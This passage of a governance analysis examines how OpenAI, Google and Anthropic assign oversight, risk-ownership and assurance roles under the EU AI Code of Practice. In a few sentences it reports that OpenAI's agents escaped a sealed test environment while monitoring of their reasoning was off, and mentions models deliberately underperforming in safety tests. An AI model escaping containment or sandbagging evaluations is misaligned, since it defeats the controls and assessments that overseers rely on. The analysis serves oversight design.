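It is less certain that the SSC counts as independent on the strict reading, which also requires independence from investors. The Foundation is a major shareholder, and most SSC members probably sit on the PBC's board. However, other investors do not appoint them, and under the mission-only rule they may not consider investors' interests in safety decisions. The SSC is therefore more independent than an ordinary audit committee but less independent than Anthropic's trust.

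The greater doubt is whether the SSC is suitable. It has the power and, since September, more of the expertise, but OpenAI has not shown that the committee has the staff and information it needs. The July incident does not settle this, because the executives missed the danger too. To persuade the AI Office, OpenAI would have to produce the SSC's papers from May to July 2026 and show what has changed in its reporting since then.

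However well the SSC worked, OpenAI would not currently qualify for the Code's presumption, because it has assigned EU oversight to the Irish board. The SSC receives updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and OpenAI could argue that this already makes it a second overseer, but receiving updates is a much smaller job than overseeing how the company assesses and reduces its risks. The published text does not give the SSC that larger job for EU purposes, although people inside OpenAI evidently think the SSC has it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni protested against their dismissal as safety researchers. They wrote to the SSC, among others, because it holds "oversight responsibility for safety".

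OpenAI probably chose the Irish board because it designates the Irish company as the provider, and it may also have wanted to keep an American nonprofit's committee out of European proceedings. The choice is still odd, because the Irish directors can do little about how OpenAI trains and tests models in California, while the committee with a mandate over that work has no stated EU role.

OpenAI now answers mainly to two attorneys general for the SSC's resources. If OpenAI named the SSC as an overseer alongside the Irish board, Measure 8.2 would cover those resources, and the AI Office could ask about them too.

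## Oversight at Google: DeepMind's councils and Alphabet's board

Google has several internal bodies that review its AI models, but no body above the business like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit. Its councils consist mainly of executives and staff. The board of Google's parent, Alphabet, holds the power to supervise those executives, and it created a risk committee in October 2025. That committee is the kind of overseer the Code describes, but its charter does not mention AI. Google's public safety framework does not name an overseer for systemic risk.

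### A research unit inside a listed group

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, is a unit of Google, which Alphabet wholly owns. DeepMind's councils are part of the group's management. In the Code's terms, Alphabet's board has the supervisory function because it can overrule or dismiss Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists ten directors. Seven are independent under Nasdaq rules, including the chair, John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University. The other three are Pichai and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The founders hold shares with ten votes each, which gave them 52.7% of the total vote in April 2026. If they agree, they can elect or remove any director, so Alphabet's board has much less protection from its largest shareholders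 than Anthropic's trust has.

It is uncertain which Google company is the provider of Gemini. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the directors' responsibilities extend to matters that may present a material risk to the group's subsidiaries, so oversight by Alphabet's board would fit the company's own rules whichever subsidiary the AI Office treats as the provider.

### Who reviews a Gemini model

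Google has publicly described five bodies with some role in reviewing AI risk:

- **The AGI Safety Council** analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and recommends safety measures. Google DeepMind (2025) named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, as the council's leader.
- **The Responsibility and Safety Council** is an internal review group at DeepMind. In a report to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, Google (2025) called it "Google DeepMind's governance body". It reviews early ethics and safety assessments of new capabilities, gives feedback while a model is in development, and later examines test results. Its decisions "inform releases".
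- **The Trust and Compliance Council** belongs to Google as a whole. Kent Walker, the chief legal officer of Google and Alphabet, co-chairs it. He also oversees the teams responsible for responsible AI development, risk and compliance.
- **The Launch Review forum** at DeepMind "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Other forums review the launch of products that use the models.
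- **The AGI Futures Council** consists of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, including priorities for technical safety and security.

It is unclear how these bodies fit together. The descriptions of the two DeepMind councils date from April 2025. When Google described its governance forums in February 2026, it named the Launch Review forum and the AGI Futures Council but neither of the other two DeepMind bodies. The Responsibility and Safety Council may still examine a model before the Launch Review forum approves it, or the forum may have taken over the council's work. The Trust and Compliance Council was still active in April 2026, when Alphabet described Walker as its current co-chair.

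### How the council names disappeared

Google DeepMind's main policy on dangerous capabilities is its Frontier Safety Framework. The policy defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards, and "alert thresholds" slightly below them. Its governance wording has changed considerably since February 2025.

Under version 2.0 of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025), when a model reached an alert threshold, staff would draw up a response plan, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve it. The text gave the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust and Compliance Council as examples. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework. The words "such as" and "and/or" let Google send a plan to only one of the three councils or to a different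 body, but an outsider could at least tell which bodies were likely to be involved.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) came out on 22 September, about ten weeks after the Commission published the Code. It no longer included any of the three names or the promise that a governance body would approve the response plan. Instead, it required an unnamed "appropriate governance function" to approve the safety case, a structured argument that the company had reduced the risks enough, before DeepMind deployed a model that had reached a critical level.

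Version 3.0 was stricter in one respect. It required approval of the safety case before any external deployment, while version 2.0 had required it only before general release. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, version 3.0 also required approval before large-scale use inside Google. However, its text no longer included the earlier check.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, added a three-sentence section on governance. Google states that it has a "well-established and comprehensive internal governance structure" and that every level of the company has "clearly defined" duties for assessing and reducing risk. It adds that the structure includes legal, compliance and safety reviews, with procedures for escalating concerns. The statement about duties closely follows Measure 8.1 of the Code but does not name any body or officer.

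Under version 3.1, once a model has reached one of the framework's capability levels, Google can deploy it externally only if the unnamed governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. For risks from misalignment and automated AI research, the same rule covers high-risk internal uses. The function can also allow a small release to trusted testers without a full capability assessment. It is most likely the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases, but Google has not confirmed this, and a "function" could even be a single executive.

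frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the update an improvement overall, mainly because Google now tracks some risks earlier. That is a fair judgement of the technical parts. The framework also covers all four of the Code's risks, unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

However, outsiders now know less about Google's governance than they did in early 2025. When the Future of Life Institute compared version 3.0 with the Code's oversight role, it had to use version 2.0 to identify Google's overseers. The current text does not support the conclusion that the three councils still have their old tasks, though a reader of the comparison could easily draw it.

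Version 3.1 was still the newest on Google DeepMind's list at the end of July 2026. Google may have issued a later version since, or it may use a separate document for the EU, as OpenAI does. Version 3.0 described its regular review as a check on the management of "systemic risk", the Code's term, and version 3.1 replaced this with "significant and severe risk". That change is consistent with a separate EU document, but Google may just have wanted the framework to use the same terms throughout.

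### Can executives be an independent body?

Google could argue that its councils qualify for the presumption as they are, because the Code names "councils" as an example of suitable independent bodies. The drafters added that option after the third draft of March 2025, which came out a month after Google published a framework naming three councils. They may have had such bodies in mind, but their notes do not confirm it.

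There is also a good practical case for oversight by executives. Legg has worked on AGI for much of his career, and few outside directors could question a test of a model's ability to deceive as well as he could. The Responsibility and Safety Council hears about new capabilities while DeepMind is still developing a model, when changes are relatively easy. Alphabet's board met eight times in 2025 and also had to supervise the rest of a very large company, so it may hear of a problem too late to do anything about it.

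Executives can also be independent of a particular project, as when a member of the Responsibility and Safety Council has no stake in the model under review. Walker's post is at Google and Alphabet, not DeepMind, so members of the Trust and Compliance Council can presumably disagree with DeepMind's leaders without fearing for their own jobs. Of the three councils, it has the best claim to independence from the people who build the models.

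That independence does not extend to Pichai, because the executives on all three councils ultimately answer to him. If he wanted to release a model quickly to keep up with a rival, council members who objected would be opposing the person who influences their pay, promotion and future at the company. Some would object anyway, but the Code's overseers are supposed to supervise the top executives, and a body whose members depend on those executives cannot do this reliably.

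Alphabet takes a similar view of its own directors' independence. It does not count Pichai, Page or Brin as independent, although the two founders have not led the company since 2019. Only independent directors may sit on its audit and risk committees. Nasdaq's rules do not bind the AI Office, but Google would have trouble arguing that an executive barred from these committees is independent enough to take their place.

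The Code's structure is also a reason to doubt that the councils can fill the oversight role. The Code already gives executives two roles, ownership and support. If a council of executives could take on oversight too, the same small group could manage the risks, check how they are managed and oversee that checking. The problem is clearest with the Launch Review forum, which decides whether a model is safe enough to release. As overseer, it would have to examine its own decisions.

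A council of executives is therefore not a suitable independent body under the Code, even on the lenient reading of "independent". Google could make a council suitable by giving it a majority of outside members with fixed terms and direct access to Alphabet's board. But Google would make better use of the councils' expertise and early access by requiring them to send their findings to a committee of directors. The directors would get the technical knowledge they lack, and the councils could keep their present members.

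The AGI Futures Council is a harder case because it includes directors. Its independence depends on which ones, since Pichai, Page and Brin are all members of Alphabet's board. But even a council of independent directors would lack the right mandate, because it advises the board on the long-term development of AGI and doesn't oversee anything on the board's behalf. Its members could discuss safety priorities without seeing the test results for the next Gemini model.

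### The committee that came out of a lawsuit

Alphabet's board has a Risk and Compliance Committee that resulted from a shareholder settlement. In 2021 investors sued directors and officers on the company's behalf, alleging that they were responsible for anticompetitive practices in advertising, search and the Google Play store. Under the settlement, Alphabet would spend $500 million over ten years on its compliance structure, and a separate board committee would take over risk and compliance from the audit committee (Insurance Journal, 2025). Scott+Scott's *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), filed by the investors' lawyers, lists the committee first among the settlement's benefits.

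A federal judge in California approved the deal on 30 September 2025, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, and entered final judgment on 22 October. Alphabet adopted the committee's charter the same day. In his letter to shareholders the following April, Hennessy presented the committee as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and did not mention the lawsuit.

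Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) explains that the court can still enforce the settlement that created the committee, which offers some reassurance to anyone who doubts that the committee will last. OpenAI's safety committee has comparable backing from two attorneys general. But the investors' case was about competition law, so the court has no obvious reason to ask whether Alphabet's committee looks at biological weapons or loss of control.

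The settlement also called for a regulation and compliance committee of senior vice presidents that reports to Pichai. This could be a new body or a new form of the Trust and Compliance Council, which existed before the settlement. Either way, it is a management committee with the same lack of independence.

### Does the remit cover frontier models?

The charter of Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee directs it to help the board oversee the group's "principal legal, policy, reputational and operational risks" and its compliance with the law. The charter does not mention AI or frontier models, but Google can reasonably argue that the remit covers them. The committee monitors compliance with foreign as well as American laws, and it cannot oversee compliance with the AI Act without considering, to some extent, how Google assesses and mitigates systemic risk.

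Alphabet's board told shareholders in the 2026 proxy statement that the committee helps to oversee the company's principal risks, "including those related to AI, as needed".

There are three problems with relying on this remit. The first is that the charter covers risks "facing Alphabet", while the Code covers risks to society. The two often overlap. For example, a terrorist attack planned with Gemini's help would also be a legal and reputational disaster for Google. But a model that made millions of people slightly easier to manipulate might do a lot of harm without hurting Alphabet, and a committee that looked only at the company's exposure could ignore it.

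The second problem is that the words "as needed" leave open who decides when the committee needs to look at AI, and how often. The Code makes systemic risk oversight a standing responsibility, so a committee that took it up only when management or the board saw a reason to would not fully meet that responsibility.

The most serious difficulty is that the charter excludes from the committee's responsibility any risks over which the board or another committee exercises "direct oversight". In the same 2026 statement, the board said that "the entire Board — not just a single committee" oversees Alphabet's strategies and plans for AI. If that counts as direct oversight, the charter takes AI risk away from the committee that would best fit the Code.

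The board made these statements in reply to a shareholder proposal. The Shareholder Association for Research & Education, acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, had asked Alphabet to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. It pointed out that Microsoft, Cisco and other companies had given at least one board committee responsibility for AI. It also said that Alphabet had removed civil and human rights from its committees' charters in October 2025. That removal matters because systemic risk under the AI Act includes risks to fundamental rights.

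The board recommended voting against the proposal. It argued that AI affects so many parts of the business that every director should be involved, and that broad charters let the committees respond to new risks as they arise. The first argument is partly persuasive for a company that puts AI into nearly all its products. But it is not a good reason to leave the committee's role vague, because the whole board can discuss AI strategy while one committee examines the safety evidence.

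Investors had raised the issue before. The Investor Alliance for Human Rights' *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024) supported a similar request and complained that it was unclear how the board resolved conflicts between Google's AI principles and its financial goals. A broader proposal on the board's oversight of risk received 8.4% of the votes in 2023, according to ICCR (2023), a coalition of faith-based and other investors. Such vote shares are a poor measure of what most shareholders think, since Page and Brin can defeat any proposal by themselves.

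### How well could the committee do the job?

The committee has strong formal powers. It can investigate any matter it considers necessary, with full access to Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. It can hire its own experts at the company's expense without management's consent. It reviews whether Alphabet has enough staff and resources to manage risk, which is close to the task Measure 8.2 gives management bodies. Managers responsible for risk may contact the committee directly at any time. Neither Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy nor OpenAI's published agreements give an overseer such complete rights to information.

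The risk committee's members may not have the time or background to use these powers on AI. Roger Ferguson, the chair, is chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners, an investment firm. Marty Chávez is a partner at Sixth Street Partners, another investment firm, and Robin Washington is president and chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce. The same three people make up the audit committee, which met 13 times in 2025, and Washington also chairs the compensation committee. The risk committee started in late October 2025 and met once that year. Its charter requires at least four meetings a year.

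According to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Is Rethinking Board Risk Oversight*, a separate risk committee means risk no longer has to compete with finance for meeting time, but too many committees can overlap and overload their members. Alphabet has both problems to some extent. Its risk committee covers operational risk, its audit committee covers operations and infrastructure, and the *Audit Committee* charter still has the audit committee discuss the company's "major risk exposures" with management.

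Ferguson and Washington were also defendants in the antitrust suit, according to Alphabet's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*. So were most of their fellow directors, and a settlement does not establish that any of them did wrong. But with Ferguson and Washington as members, the new committee brought few new people to the oversight of risk.

The committee's usual sources of information could be a further weakness. The board says it regularly meets privately with key managers, including the chief legal officer and the chief compliance officer "as appropriate". These managers can explain what the AI Act requires, but they don't test Gemini. The committee can summon DeepMind's safety researchers at any time, but it would first have to know what to ask them. A regular report from the AGI Safety Council or the Responsibility and Safety Council would solve this.

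The table applies the checklist to all the candidates. The first column combines the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the Trust and Compliance Council.

| Point | Executive councils | Launch Review forum | AGI Futures Council | Risk and Compliance Committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Possible reviewers of response plans in 2025; current tasks unclear | Approves model releases | Advises on the long-term effects of AGI | Company risks and legal compliance; AI "as needed" |
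| Membership | Internal reviewers, with executives in the lead | Unclear | Senior managers and Alphabet directors | Three independent directors |
| Independence | At best from the project under review, not from Pichai | Weak, since it makes the decisions an overseer would examine | Depends on which directors belong to it | From management, but not from the founders' votes |
| Information | Early and technical | Reviews models before release | Unclear | Can demand any record and question any employee |
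| Resources | Expert members | Unclear | Unclear | Can hire advisers; members have little time |
| Power to act | Mostly advice; in 2025, possible approval of response plans | Can withhold approval | Recommendations only | Can investigate and take concerns to the full board |
| Written record | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Must keep minutes |

### What is missing and what is only unpublished

Much of what is unclear in the table may be clear inside Google, which could have detailed charters for its councils and an internal document that identifies the "appropriate governance function". The AI Office may also hold a fuller version of the Framework than the public does. If that version names the overseer, the vague public text does not breach Measure 8.1. If it only repeats that responsibilities are "clearly defined", Google fails the basic duty to allocate responsibilities, which requires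 saying who has each one.

The committee's charter is public and contains no explicit mandate for AI or systemic risk. The board may still have assigned the committee this oversight, because the charter lets either the board or the committee itself add topics to the committee's work. A short resolution would be enough, and Alphabet would not have to publish it.

The board's reply to shareholders makes it unlikely that the risk committee had a standing duty to oversee systemic risk from Gemini, at least up to April 2026. Investors were asking for almost exactly that, so the board had every reason to mention it if it existed. More likely, the full board has the role. Google would then face the same objection as OpenAI with its Irish directors, that a full board probably does not meet the presumption. But Google would have a stronger argument than OpenAI under the basic duty, because Alphabet's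 board has far more power than the Irish directors over the people who build the models.

Google could remove most of the doubt by adding one sentence to the Risk and Compliance Committee's charter that makes the committee responsible for systemic risk from AI models, including risks to people outside the company. It could also change who sits on the committee. The three current members all hold senior posts in finance or business. Two independent directors, Hennessy, a computer scientist, and Frances Arnold, a professor of chemical engineering and biochemistry at the California Institute of Technology, serve on the nominating and governance committee instead.

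## Executive roles: who owns the risk and who checks the owners

Below the directors and trustees, the Code expects the executives who run research or products to own the risk. It expects another executive, who runs neither, to support and monitor them.

The risk owners are easy to identify at all three companies, but the support executive is much harder to identify because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework do not assign that role to anyone. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) does much of that job, but the last publicly known RSO was also one of the company's research leaders.

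### The six duties of Anthropic's RSO

Anthropic promised to appoint an RSO in the first version of its policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, notes that later versions kept the promise. Version 3.4, from July 2026, lists six duties, and they fall under different roles in the Code:

1. Proposing updates to the policy is support, because it improves the process that the owners follow.
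2. Approving development and deployment decisions is ownership. Whoever approves a release accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf.
3. Reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy is monitoring.
4. Overseeing the policy's implementation, including whether it has sufficient resources, is a mixture. The RSO is responsible for carrying out the policy, which is an owner's job, but also has to check that other teams do their part.
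5. Receiving and addressing reports that the company may have broken the policy is monitoring.
6. Interpreting the policy is support when another team needs to know what a rule means. It becomes part of ownership when the answer determines whether the RSO's own approval is enough.

Most of the listed duties involve support or monitoring, but the second matters most. It covers "relevant" decisions about models in general, so the RSO may have to approve a release that falls between the periodic Risk Reports, which the RSO and the chief executive sign off. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale is less clear about who has the final say. Stokel-Walker quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas and could not recall any explicit mandate for the board to decide on releases.

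The policy also has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. Both must approve a Risk Report, so presumably either can block it. The RSO's veto may be weak in practice, however, because the policy has no rule on who can appoint or remove the RSO, and a chief executive can normally replace a senior employee who keeps refusing.

### Kaplan and the Code's ban

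Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became RSO in October 2024, taking over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder who was then chief technology officer. *Jared Kaplan*, a profile on the website Neuronfeed, still described him as RSO in June 2026. He probably still held the post in December, but Anthropic's policy does not name the holder.

The Code bars one person from holding both jobs, so Kaplan cannot be Anthropic's support executive while he leads research. It would be a weak defence for Anthropic to say that a chief science officer sets scientific direction and leaves others to manage the researchers, because he would still be responsible for work that makes the models more capable. McCandlish would have had the same problem.

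Nothing in the Code prevents Kaplan from being RSO. He would make a good risk owner, alongside chief executive Dario Amodei and head of product Ami Vora, who took over the product organisation in January 2026. But if Kaplan is a risk owner, the monitoring he does as RSO can't count towards the support role, and Anthropic has to find somebody else for that role.

The Code requires a member of the top management for both executive roles. The policy describes the RSO only as "a designated member of staff", so Anthropic could appoint someone several levels below top management. Other parts of the policy imply a senior post but don't require one. The RSO approves decisions together with the chief executive, and staff must be able to report a suspected breach to "at least one executive who does not report to the RSO", which suggests that some executives may report to the RSO.

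As RSO, Kaplan is senior enough for the support role because he is a co-founder and chief science officer, but his job as chief science officer also disqualifies him from it. If Anthropic appointed an RSO from outside research and products, it would also have to make that person part of top management.

An RSO of that kind could probably be the support executive and still keep the power to approve releases, because a person who can only refuse a release is not running research or products. But the RSO would still help make decisions they were supposed to monitor, so someone else would have to check those decisions.

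### Who else could do it at Anthropic

Jack Clark, another co-founder, may be the best candidate. Anthropic announced in March 2026 that he would become head of public benefit and lead a new institute that includes the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what the company's models can do. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), the prospectus describes this team as analysing, before each release, whether a model could help cyberattackers. Unless Anthropic has reorganised again since, Clark would therefore already oversee part of the risk assessment without running model development or products. He would also need responsibility for assessing chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation. Some of that work probably takes place inside the research organisation.

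The Head of Integrity & Compliance could also serve as the support executive. One of Anthropic's job advertisements describes a post under this person that involves testing the company's controls and running its central system for tracking risks. A support executive needs both. But according to another advertisement, the corporate compliance team deals with bribery, corruption, employee conduct and outside suppliers. An expert in those subjects would need technical staff to judge whether a model had deliberately underperformed in a safety test.

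Two existing arrangements cover part of the role. The executive who receives reports of noncompliance independently of the RSO already partly checks the RSO. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised reporting procedure, with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. In 2024 the company also planned an Executive Risk Council to oversee its security programmes, but this would be a council rather than an executive and would cover only security.

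Whoever takes the role will need access to the directors. Sharma also reports that, according to the prospectus, a safety and risk committee of the board helps to oversee the safety and security of Anthropic's models. This is the kind of committee that the presumption on oversight requires. If its mandate covers all four of the Code's risks, Anthropic comes closer to filling the oversight role than its safety policy suggests. If the support executive reported to the committee regularly, its members would hear about those risks from someone other than the two people who approve releases.

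### Should one person do both jobs?

Giving a leading researcher the job of checking safety has advantages. Kaplan co-wrote the 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models", which showed that a language model's performance improves predictably with its size, training data and the computation used to train it. He also helped develop Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. Someone with that background is more likely than a lawyer to notice that a test has underestimated a model, and researchers will find it harder to dismiss the objection.

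A head of research can also act faster than a separate monitor. If a model behaves strangely during training, they can pause the run that afternoon. A monitor first has to find out about the problem and then persuade the people who control the computers to act. Splitting the roles may also lead owners to treat safety as the monitor's job. The Code addresses this by keeping the owners responsible for the risk even when another executive assesses it.

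The main argument for separation is that people are poor judges of their own work. Even acting in good faith, a researcher who has spent a year on a model and chosen its tests will tend to believe the tests when the model passes. Commercial pressure makes this bias worse. Sharma describes a launch where the company has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing capacity, but the safety team wants more testing. The executive responsible for that launch has many reasons to find the existing evidence sufficient.

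Anthropic's first year under its policy shows that a company can be candid when it checks itself. In October 2024 it published a list of its own lapses, with details few companies volunteer. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. But Anthropic also concluded on its own that the lapses posed minimal risk, and then doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work. That decision may well have been right, but outsiders have little basis for judging it because the same company found the fault, assessed its seriousness and changed the rule.

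Since 2013, EU law has required the head of a bank's risk management function to be an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for it. A smaller bank may give the job to another senior person if there is no conflict of interest. The bank cannot remove the head of risk without the prior approval of the directors who supervise management. The Code has a similar separation but no protection against dismissal, so a company could replace an inconvenient support executive and still comply with the Code's wording.

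The argument for separating the roles is stronger, mainly because the Code preserves most of the advantages of joining them. A head of research who knows more about safety than anyone else in the company can still stop a training run or reject a release as a risk owner. The Code only prevents the company from treating that person as the check on their own decisions. A company that wants to keep the roles together can give up the presumption and argue that its arrangement satisfies the basic duty, but it would still have to show that someone other than the risk owner does some real monitoring.

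The Code does not give the support executive a veto, but Sharma's advice to boards would partly make up for this. He recommends that companies specify who can pause a release and who can override the pause, and record the reasons for an override before the release. He also suggests that the chief financial officer calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. A support executive could more easily insist on more testing if the company already knew it could afford to wait.

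### OpenAI: an advisory group and three officers

OpenAI's chief executive is a risk owner. Stokel-Walker explains that the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The heads of research and products would also be risk owners. In 2025 OpenAI made Mark Chen its chief research officer and hired Fidji Simo to run its applications business. Whoever held those posts in December 2026 would fit the Code's description.

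The SAG cannot fill either executive role, because it is an advisory group and the Code calls for individual members of top management. It also depends on the people it advises. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership appoints SAG members for one-year terms, so leaders could drop a persistent critic by not renewing the appointment.

The group's advice is still useful to whoever does hold the support role. It informs OpenAI's written justification for accepting a model's risks, so the AI Office could compare the advice with the decision. If the leadership had often gone against the advice, OpenAI would have to explain why.

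Three officers could serve as the support executive. The Head of Preparedness is closest to the work, because the Preparedness team tests models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has had trouble keeping the post filled. Aleksander Madry, the first head, moved to other work in 2024, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who later led the team, moved to recruiting in 2025. OpenAI advertised the job that December, and Altman announced in February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked at Anthropic, would take it. No one has held the post for long. A new head can be as good as a long-serving one, but a monitor needs time to learn where problems tend to get overlooked.

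The Head of Preparedness may also not be senior enough. OpenAI advertised the job as part of its Safety Systems team, so whoever holds it probably reports to the Head of Safety Systems and may not belong to top management. The job's subject matter is also narrower than the Code's. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, but not manipulation. The newer framework covers manipulation, but OpenAI says its approach to assessing that risk is at an early stage and expects to rely mostly on monitoring models after release. There may therefore be nobody in charge of assessing all four of the Code's risks.

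The Head of Safety Systems, a post Johannes Heidecke held in 2025, is a stronger candidate because the job is broader and more senior. Whether the Code's ban applies to this post is debatable, because Safety Systems also develops safeguards that become part of the finished model, and a strict reader could call that product development. The better reading is that the ban covers activities that create risk, and building a safeguard reduces it. But the person who designs a safeguard should not be the only one to judge whether it works. The arrangement also loses much of its value if the Head of Safety Systems reports to the head of research, though the Code's wording permits that reporting line.

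The Chief Compliance Officer is the easiest role to reconcile with the ban. Scott Schools, formerly of Uber, took that post in October 2024 and had no responsibility for research or products. The Frontier Governance Framework also refers to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of whether the risk management functions follow it, which is monitoring in the Code's sense. The role's weakness is technical, because a compliance officer can establish that a team ran every required test but not whether the tests were good.

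OpenAI could combine the strengths of these posts by naming one executive to monitor risk and having the Preparedness team report its risk assessments to that person. The Head of Safety Systems would be the natural choice if that post answers directly to Altman. Otherwise, the Chief Compliance Officer would be a safer choice under the Code. Altman should not then let the same executive make release decisions on his behalf, because that person would own the risks they are supposed to monitor.

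The Hugging Face breach shows why the choice of monitor matters. A support executive with a clear mandate would have been the obvious person to review the staff's advice of 27 June 2026 that the test could continue. It is not public whether anyone outside the team running the test had the authority to overrule it.

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, the designated provider, has no head of research who could own the risk, so OpenAI must rely on executives of the American group. The Irish directors would need to know who those executives are and have the right to question them.

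### Google: a lawyer above the business and experts inside it

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is the obvious risk owner for Gemini. He oversees the research and, since October 2024, the team behind the Gemini app. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, is another likely owner. In 2025 Google also made him its chief AI architect, to bring the models into its products faster. The executives who run Search and Google Cloud would own the risks from their own uses of Gemini.

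The support role is hard to assign because the people who know most about AI safety work for Hassabis. Shane Legg, the chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025. He could be a support executive if he has no responsibility for developing Gemini, but that will be hard for the chief scientist of a research unit to show. Anca Dragan, who has headed DeepMind's work on AI safety and alignment, has a similar difficulty because she also works inside the organisation that builds the models.

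DeepMind's responsibility team is further from model development. As of 2025, Helen King was its vice president, and she chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Lila Ibrahim, then DeepMind's chief operating officer. King's title resembles one of the Code's examples for the support role. But Google is much larger than Anthropic or OpenAI and has many vice presidents, so the title alone does not place her in top management. Ibrahim was senior enough, but a chief operating officer helps run the whole unit, including its research.

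Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, best meets the formal conditions. He is part of top management, does not run research or products, and already oversees Google's risk and compliance teams. Unlike DeepMind's safety leads, he does not work for Hassabis.

One objection to choosing Walker is that the support executive is responsible for conducting risk assessments, while DeepMind conducts most of Gemini's. Google could solve this by having DeepMind's responsibility team report its assessments to Walker as well as to its own managers. A second objection is harder to resolve. Walker also represents the company's interests in lawsuits and dealings with governments, and a lawyer who may have to defend a decision in court has reason to be careful about recording doubts. The Code does not prohibit that conflict, but Measure 8.1 assumes that the monitor looks for problems, and a dedicated risk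 officer would be freer to write them down.

Alphabet's chief compliance officer has private access to the board's risk committee, an advantage over DeepMind's safety leads. The post would suit the support role if its holder were senior enough and had technical staff. Google has not announced a group-level executive whose main job is systemic risk from AI, and creating that post would be simpler than expanding an existing one.

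### The executive roles compared

The table lists the most plausible holders of each role, based on positions the companies have made public. The people in these positions change often, and the companies may have assigned the roles differently in the Frameworks they give the AI Office.

| Company | Ownership | Support and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | **Good fit.** Dario Amodei approves Risk Reports; Kaplan leads research; Vora took over products in January 2026. | **Not clearly filled.** The RSO does much of the work, but Kaplan cannot qualify while he leads research. Clark could, if he became responsible for all four risks. |
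| OpenAI | **Good fit.** Altman or his designate decides on releases; the chief research officer and the head of applications run the activities that create the risk. | **Candidates, but no public assignment.** The SAG is an advisory group. The Head of Preparedness may be too junior, the Head of Safety Systems may be too close to research, and the Chief Compliance Officer lacks technical staff of their own. |
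| Google | **Good fit.** Hassabis runs both the research and the Gemini app; Kavukcuoglu directs much of the technical work. | **Possible fit.** Walker is senior and separate from research and products, but DeepMind conducts the assessments. Its own safety leads work for the main risk owner. |

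## Assurance: who tells the overseers whether the process works

The executive who supports and monitors the risk owners also helps build the company's risk process, so may be slow to see its faults. The Code's assurance role therefore covers the whole process, including the support executive's part in it. None of the three companies has publicly assigned this role for systemic risk, although outsiders have started to do some of the work.

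### Testing a model and checking a process

The Hugging Face breach shows how assurance differs from a model evaluation. An evaluation might have measured how well OpenAI's agents could break out of a sealed test environment. An auditor would have looked at the arrangements around the test, such as who could stop it, which warning signs staff had to report to their superiors, and whether the monitoring was on. An auditor with no special knowledge of hacking could have checked a sample of test runs and found that the monitoring of the models' reasoning was off.

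Security certificates cover only part of the process. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certifier checks that the company identifies its security risks and has controls against them. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on a service company's controls. For a Type II report, the firm tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. Both are relevant to the Code, which requires signatories to protect their models from theft. But a company could hold both without having tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons.

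OpenAI lists its ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits under security in its Frontier Governance Framework. It also says there that it runs its models in isolated environments with restricted outbound connections by default. Less than two months after OpenAI published this, its agents escaped from a test environment. The certification and audits may still have been accurate, because that environment could have been outside their scope, but overseers who relied on them would not have learned that the containment was weak.

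ISO 42001, a newer standard, comes closer to what the Code calls for because it covers how a company manages risks from AI. It also requires certified companies to audit their AI management internally. Anthropic obtained an ISO 42001 certificate in January 2025, so it must do some auditing of this kind. However, the standard requires only that relevant managers receive the results, and the company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers.

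### Internal audit at the three companies

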